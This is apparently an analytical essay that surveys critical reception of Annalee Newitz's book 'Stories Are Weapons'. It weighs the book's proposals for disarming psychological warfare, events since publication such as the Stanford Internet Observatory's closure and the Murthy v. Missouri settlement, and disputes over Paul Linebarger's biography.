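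McNeil replies that a network for neighbors already exists, called Nextdoor, and that it has a reputation for racist posts. A smaller network limits how far a lie can spread, but it doesn't make its members kinder or better at recognizing an impostor. The Russian operators in Houston succeeded by running groups that people joined because they felt at home there.

The archive, the book's most original proposal, comes from the Coquille tribe of southwestern Oregon. Newitz told Our Opinions Are Correct that settlers and the War Department mapped the tribe's land in the 1850s, and the map then disappeared. When the tribe sought recognition, the government replied that it had no record of them. It had ended their legal status as a tribe, a policy known as termination, and they lost access to important federal programs. Newitz considers this a psychological attack as well as a legal one, because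 the government was telling people to their faces that they did not exist.

In the 1990s Jason Younker, then a graduate student in anthropology and later the tribe's chief, went to Washington with several colleagues to search the Smithsonian and the National Archives. The Smithsonian expected them to find very little and offered free photocopies. They found the map and about 60,000 documents on the Coquille, the Coos and roughly six other tribes. The tribe later gave a collection of copies to the University of Oregon at a potlatch, a ceremony in which the hosts give gifts. Other tribes in the area also have copies, so the evidence can't easily disappear again.

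Congress restored the Coquille tribe's recognition in 1989, and The New Republic dates the archive project to 1995. A listener could easily conclude from Newitz's interviews that the archive won the recognition back, but the documents are more like protection against another termination. McNeil says the government was still rejecting Coquille land claims based on historical treaty material in 2020. He thinks the revival of the potlatch was the more concrete victory, and he faults Newitz for writing that the custom faded away, because the United States had banned it until 1934.

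The archive shows that people can undo at least one kind of psyop. The government made a claim about what its records contained, so people could refute it with those records. The accusation that gay teachers are "groomers" is harder to refute with records, because no document can prove that a whole group of people is harmless.

The book ends with the public library as a model for public debate. Newitz told Rosenberg that a library offers many perspectives, including propaganda, and that "no one is trying to shove it down your throat." Librarians help visitors find answers without telling them what to think. Dery calls this a "consoling fiction," and McNeil objects that libraries have themselves become political battlegrounds. Newitz knows this and has reported on the death threats that librarians receive. The comparison is still useful because it separates keeping a text available from promoting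 it. A library can own a racist pamphlet without handing it to every visitor, whereas a feed that ranks by popularity might show it to every user.

### Who would carry this out?

Three reviewers think the proposals will fail because they depend on people who don't want them. Dery puts the odds of a social media executive doing anything to reduce profits at "less than zero," and notes that one of Newitz's interviewees said "with a grimace" that nothing would happen without the companies' consent. Colin Dickey, writing in The New Republic, considers the first responders and firebreaks nearly impossible in the current environment. The reviewer at Mal Warwick on Books says all the suggestions depend on the federal government or the companies, neither of which has shown any willingness to act.

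That last claim is too broad. Dickey himself points out that the Coquille archive needed no help from technology companies and no new law. People can also start small networks without Facebook's permission.

The ranking experiments are also relevant as a reply to Dery, at least to the argument about profit. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how much people used X or how often they shared posts. In the study by Stray and colleagues, the new rankings reduced time on Facebook by about 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by 12 seconds, but increased time on X by 19 seconds. A less hostile feed might therefore cost a company very little. But participants reported slightly worse experiences overall, and a low cost doesn't give a company a reason to change. The researchers also showed that outsiders can rerank a feed without the platform's cooperation, though only for people who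 choose to install an extension.

Events since 2024 have mostly supported the pessimists. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which helped run the Election Integrity Partnership, began to break up within two weeks of the book's publication. Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reported in June 2024 that its research director, DiResta, had left after Stanford did not renew her contract, and that others had been told to look for new jobs. Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee, whose leader had investigated the researchers, celebrated this as a "BIG WIN."

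The people involved disagree about why the Stanford Internet Observatory closed. In a statement at the time, the observatory denied that outside pressure had closed it and said that its founding grants were running out. Its new director, Jeff Hancock, told Scientific American that he had ended the rapid-response election work to align the center with his own research, and that fear of lawsuits played no part. DiResta says Stanford spent millions of dollars on the legal fight and then shut the observatory because of lawsuits, subpoenas and political pressure. Both accounts could be partly true, since an expensive controversy makes it harder to raise money. Either way, the observatory has closed and its partnership no longer tracks election rumors.

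Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking program in the United States. It replaced the program with Community Notes, in which users write corrections and the system publishes those that people with differing views rate as helpful. This gives the public a role that Newitz wanted for trained staff.

The federal government has also dismantled much of its own work on foreign influence. The Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025. Two months later, the State Department closed the office that had replaced its Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda. Sarah Rogers, a State Department official, has since released files that she said showed the center colluding with the Election Integrity Partnership, according to Lawfare. Carrying out the book's plan in late 2026 would therefore require rebuilding most of the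 institutions it relied on.

### Is disarmament censorship?

Shullenberger objects to the plan itself. He argues in the Washington Examiner that Newitz's "culture warriors" are always on the right, so a call to disarm them amounts to a call to censor fellow citizens. His best evidence is that Newitz approvingly cites Gordon's view that some ideas should be "disallowed" in the public sphere. Gordon's example is the question of whether we should solve climate change.

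He is right about that example. The question may be foolish, but it scapegoats no one and threatens no one, and a question about what to do is hard to classify as a deception. It would pass Newitz's own test for ordinary political debate and be welcome in Newitz's library.

The charge is weaker against what the Election Integrity Partnership did. America First Legal, a conservative group founded by Stephen Miller, sued its researchers in 2023 for allegedly running a mass-censorship program. Judge Terry Doughty dismissed the case on July 1, 2026. According to DiResta, he agreed that the evidence confirmed "the absence of any factual basis" for the claim that the researchers coerced platforms into censoring the plaintiffs. Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* reports that he later changed the order to a dismissal without prejudice, which allows the plaintiffs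 to refile.

However, the ruling doesn't support everything the researchers' side has said. Stanford maintained that the partnership never called for censoring speech. But in a passage quoted by Techdirt, Doughty wrote that some tickets recommended that platforms remove posts from Jim Hoft, the publisher of the Gateway Pundit website and one of the plaintiffs. A private group is free to make such a recommendation, and the platforms were free to refuse it. Still, someone whose post was removed might reasonably object to Stanford's description.

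Pressure from the government is more serious, because officials can punish a company that refuses. Two states and five social media users accused the Biden administration of such pressure in *Murthy v. Missouri*. The Supreme Court ruled against them six to three in June 2024, but only because they lacked standing, as SCOTUSblog's *Murthy v. Missouri* explains. They had not shown the kind of personal stake that would entitle them to an injunction, so the Court didn't decide whether the administration had violated the First Amendment.

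The Trump administration settled the case in March 2026. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*, the agreement bars the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the government's cybersecurity agency from threatening to punish social media companies unless they suppress protected speech. Particle News' *Judge approves 10 year decree curbing federal pressure on social media* reports that the agreement lasts ten years and covers only the accounts of the individual plaintiffs and the two states. Lawfare argues that much of the value of such settlements comes from the political story they support.

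The agreement still lets agencies give information to platforms and say publicly that a post is wrong, as long as they don't attach a threat. A version of the ticketing system could operate within those limits, even with government help. The main obstacles to reviving it are a lack of money and political will.

Firebreaks and new rankings remove nothing, and a platform has to put posts in some order anyway, but they raise a subtler problem. A company that reorders a feed to make people feel warmer toward their opponents is trying to change their political attitudes, and most of them may not notice. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, 74 percent of participants said the extension had made no difference to their experience of X. Those participants had agreed to be in a study, and a platform could get similar consent by letting users choose among several rankings and telling them what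 each one is for.

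## How was the book received?

Reviewers in the general press mostly liked *Stories Are Weapons*, though they tended to prefer its history to its conclusions. PopMatters gave the warmest review, rating the book nine out of ten and recommending it to anyone old enough to vote, partly because Newitz didn't claim it was groundbreaking. The Progressive (2024) called it "a noteworthy contribution" and raised no objections. Kirkus Reviews, a trade magazine for booksellers and librarians, found it "cogent" but placed it in a crowded genre and called its ending the "obligatory how-to-fix-it conclusion."

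Colin Dickey, in The New Republic, admired the research and called Newitz "a dogged optimist." His main reservation is about the idea of a "public" in the public sphere Newitz wants to repair. He argues that Americans have never agreed on who belongs to the public, and that the idea of a single one fell apart as excluded groups fought to join it. He adds that some people thrive on the chaos and don't want a less divided country, so it is hard to see what a peace process could offer them.

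Jennifer Szalai's New York Times review, *How America turned stories into weapons of war*, was less enthusiastic than the publisher's quotation from it suggests. The publicity text, which the Social Science Research Council reproduces, quotes Szalai as saying that Newitz explains a tangled history so well that she "never felt lost," but her sentence goes on to say that the word "psyop" sometimes seemed to be "doing a lot of heavy lifting." One of her examples is *The Bell Curve* (1994), in which Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray attributed racial disparities in economic success mainly to genetics. She wonders whether it helps to call this a psyop rather than "a terrible, odious book." She also questions the phrase "the psyops known as Jim Crow laws," because segregation laws physically restricted where Black Southerners could go as well as demoralizing them.

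The Forward's *We're in a psychological war with 'the greatest propaganda machine in history'* found the book's account of the problem compelling but was "unconvinced" by its remedies. The reviewer also thought it odd that a Jewish author had passed over the stories people tell to dehumanize American Jews. The book names Jews among the groups under attack, but it leaves out the massacre at the Tree of Life synagogue in Pittsburgh, while discussing the murders at a Black church in Charleston and the gunman at the Pizzagate restaurant.

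Scott McLemee, in Inside Higher Ed, compared Newitz to someone mapping a maze. He thought the effort could be absorbing to follow, but that the connections were not necessarily memorable. Dery said Newitz could tell "a cracking good yarn," then discussed gaps in the book's coverage of technology companies.

### Attacks from the right and the left

The two most developed attacks come from opposite political directions, and both accuse the book of being propaganda. In the Washington Examiner, Geoff Shullenberger, managing editor of the magazine Compact, compares Newitz to Edward Hunter, the journalist who coined the word "brainwashing" in 1950 for Soviet and Chinese indoctrination. Hunter's reports alarmed the American government and encouraged it to increase its own propaganda and mind-control research. Shullenberger thinks Newitz has revived this kind of warning, now with fellow Americans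 as the enemy.

McNeil attacks the book from the left, calling it "just another piece of opposing propaganda." He thinks that the country needs to disarm fascists, many of whom have real guns, and that a book about stories and social media distracts from this.

The two critics disagree about what Newitz believes. Shullenberger sees a postmodernist who judges stories by whether they are harmful or beneficial and can therefore excuse dubious ones told in self-defense. McNeil thinks Newitz naively divides the world into truth and deception. The preface gives each of them some support. Newitz writes that a story becomes a weapon if it can change your behavior, a test that doesn't depend on whether the story is true. But the preface also makes "true accounts of our nation's past" a part of disarmament, and Newitz's most developed proposal is an archive of government documents, so it is hard to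 read the book as a defense of useful lies.

Shullenberger also misreads a passage in the preface. He quotes Newitz's frustration that no scientific instrument could prove the harm done by words, and says this explains the need for projects such as the Stanford Internet Observatory. But in the next sentence, Newitz turns to fiction as another way to get at the truth.

Shullenberger and McNeil both think the book is too kind to American military intelligence. Shullenberger says Linebarger is largely its hero. McNeil objects to calling Linebarger "progressive" and "utopian" when he planned to drop counterfeit money and fake identity papers into socialist countries. McNeil suspects that Newitz was generous because they needed access to military sources, but he offers no evidence for this.

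The portrait of Linebarger does seem generous. Szalai, who doesn't object to it, says the book contrasts his idealism with Bernays's cynicism. Newitz has a reason for the generosity, since the first edition of Linebarger's handbook ended with a call for psychological disarmament, and he proposed open borders, investment in public education and a free press. But as Rosenberg notes, Linebarger removed the passage from the second edition, when the Cold War no longer seemed likely to end. A reader who thinks the passage shows his real views has to explain why he gave it up after six years.

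The charge fits the whole book less well. Newitz blames the War Department for helping to destroy Indigenous nations and the CIA for helping to overthrow an elected government in Guatemala. Dickey also concluded from the book that American psyops have had a mixed record at best, which would be an odd message for Army publicity.

McNeil complains more broadly that Newitz treats racism and even genocide as matters of words and ideas and avoids the material conditions behind them. He particularly dislikes the opening of chapter 7, where Newitz asks readers to take harm from psychological war as seriously as damage from total war. Szalai's remark about Jim Crow is a milder version of the same objection.

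He overstates it somewhat. The settlers who believed in the "last Indian" got land, and United Fruit got its plantations back. Newitz told Rosenberg that ending a tribe's legal status amounted to "economic and social and cultural destruction." But Newitz seems to treat these interests as facts about particular cases, not as part of an explanation of why some stories spread and others don't. A settler who stood to gain a farm had a motive to believe its owners had died out, however well or badly anyone told the story.

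### Did Sun Yat-sen make Linebarger an anti-communist?

The easiest of McNeil's criticisms to check is about a sentence on Linebarger's childhood. Linebarger's father worked for Sun Yat-sen, the founder of the Chinese republic. According to the passage McNeil quotes, Sun became the boy's godfather, "inspiring in the little boy a fierce anti-communism." McNeil points out that Sun spent his last years allied with the Chinese Communists and accepted Soviet support. Sun kept the alliance together until he died in 1925, and Chiang Kai-shek later turned on the Communists.

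The dates support McNeil. Linebarger was eleven when Sun died. A catalogue of his manuscripts at the University of Kansas places him at school in Shanghai from 1920 to 1922, in Baden-Baden, Germany, from 1923 to 1925, and back in Shanghai in 1926. If this is right, he was in Europe for most of the time Sun was working with the Communists. The catalogue includes a warning that its sources conflict, and Newitz, who read his diaries, places him in China for the two years up to October 1926. Even on that timetable, he and Sun were both in China at the same time for only a few months.

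Sun was not a Communist. In January 1923 he and a Soviet envoy, Adolf Joffe, issued a joint statement saying Sun did not think the Soviet system could work in China. A godson could have picked up some skepticism from him, but hardly a fierce hostility to the people Sun was working with.

Linebarger certainly learned to admire Sun. *Painwise in Space* (Elms, 1998) describes how, on his first voyage to China at age five, he was stood on the ship captain's table to give a speech endorsing Sun's teachings. His father went on presenting him to audiences as a little comrade in the Chinese revolution. But his anti-communism more likely came later, and from someone other than Sun. According to the Kansas catalogue, from 1930 to 1936 he was private secretary to his father, who was then legal adviser to the Nationalist government while it was fighting the Communists. SF Encyclopedia's *Smith, Cordwainer*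 describes the younger Linebarger as right-wing and says he helped prop up Chiang's regime, which it calls one of his father's causes.

The most defensible version of Newitz's sentence is that loyalty to Sun's movement eventually made Linebarger an enemy of the Communists. That is a different and less flattering claim, because it ties his politics to Chiang's government rather than to a revered founder. The argument about psyops doesn't depend on this point, but the slip supports McNeil's complaint about loose sourcing, as do the overstated figure for Russia's reach on Facebook and the description of Linebarger as a career military man.

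### Could the three marks describe the left?

Shullenberger's charge that Newitz's "culture warriors" are always on the right can also be tested. In an academic review for E-International Relations (2026), Luke Herrington welcomed the book's archival research and its account of how science fiction writers shaped military doctrine. But he called its treatment of the culture war its most controversial contribution and warned that some readers would find it "biased or polemical," though he told them not to skip the book for that reason.

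The preface's definition does not tie scapegoating, deception and violent threats to either party, and examples on the left that partly fit it are easy to find. In 2019 Hillary Clinton called Jill Stein, the Green Party's 2016 presidential candidate, a Russian asset. This portrayed an American as working for a foreign adversary, but the fit is only partial because Clinton accused a single politician and did not threaten her.

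The Forward mentions a closer match, a poster at a New York protest the week the book came out that read "Zionists are not Jews are not human." The poster denies a group's humanity, which comes close to claiming that the group should not exist. Newitz counts that claim as a threat when people make it about trans teenagers.

McNeil's own review comes close to the third mark. He says fascists largely control one of the two main parties, and he quotes Simone de Beauvoir, writing about the Nazis, on the obligation to destroy oppressors and those who serve them. McNeil himself asks only for a way of "disarming and neutralizing fascism." He would presumably say that calling a fascist dangerous isn't scapegoating. But Newitz observes in the preface that most people in these campaigns believe they are fighting for the truth, so sincerity can't distinguish a warning from a psyop.

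The hardest case for Newitz is the Ghost Dance, a movement they admire. On a strict reading, its vision of a continent without settlers could count as a threat. Newitz told Rosenberg that the movement was not associated with violence, though the government portrayed it that way. The United States was also removing the dancers, who were in no position to remove anyone. This is a good answer, but it depends on who holds power, which the three marks don't mention. McNeil's complaint that Newitz neglects power relations has some merit here, even for readers who don't share his politics.

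Not all the book's villains are conservatives. Its chapter on comics covers the 1950s panic over them, and The Progressive says an alarmist who largely fabricated his research findings spurred that panic. The alarmist was Fredric Wertham, a liberal psychiatrist who ran a clinic in Harlem and testified against school segregation.

Shullenberger is therefore mostly right about the choice of cases, but the definition does not require that choice. Newitz might reply that the right uses these weapons much more often. That may be true, but showing it would require comparing campaigns from both sides, and the book's main cases are about race science, LGBTQ people in schools and attacks on feminist stories.

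### The trouble with calling it a war

Friendly and hostile reviewers share several opinions of the book. Several think Newitz uses the word "psyop" too broadly, and most doubt that the proposals would work, with PopMatters the clearest exception. Most enjoy the history. Even McNeil, who calls the book's structure haphazard, thinks the comics chapter is one of the better ones and that Newitz is most comfortable as a critic of art.

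Their most interesting agreement is about the metaphor of war. Szalai says military language has an emotional effect, which is presumably why Newitz uses it. People become defensive when they hear that someone is attacking them with a psyop. But the language also divides everyone into two sides, and people start to approve of whatever helps their own. She notes that Newitz is appalled by online arguments that turn into death threats, and suggests that such threats become more likely when people equate stories with violent attacks.

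Shullenberger similarly asks how citizens can be both the democracy that needs defending and the enemy. McNeil, by contrast, thinks the comparison makes real war seem less serious, and that if Newitz meant it, the book would have a plan for opponents who cannot be persuaded and who own guns.

Newitz partly answers this by proposing that we picture public life as a library instead of a battlefield, so the battlefield metaphor is meant to be temporary. Szalai acknowledges that the book recognizes its limits. But most of the book teaches readers to notice weapons "when they come flying at us," a phrase The Progressive quotes, and a reader who learns this well may find it hard to see an opponent as a fellow visitor to the library.

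### Since publication

The Library of Congress invited Newitz to its National Book Festival on August 24, 2024, for a session called "Words at War: Misinformation Then and Now." The other speaker was Peter Pomerantsev, a Ukrainian-born British writer on propaganda who had just published a book about a British propagandist of the Second World War. The pairing made sense because Newitz's preface cites his earlier work for the idea that military influence operations have spread into civilian conflicts. This idea is close to Newitz's concept of weapons transfer, but Pomerantsev writes from a more international perspective.

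W. W. Norton's British arm released the paperback on July 18, 2025. The Social Science Research Council lists the book under the year 2025 in an online library of research, but the entry is largely the publisher's own description and doesn't show that researchers have used the book's ideas. Herrington's review, published in April 2026, almost two years after the first edition, is better evidence of academic interest. Herrington recommends the book as a contribution to the literature on information warfare.
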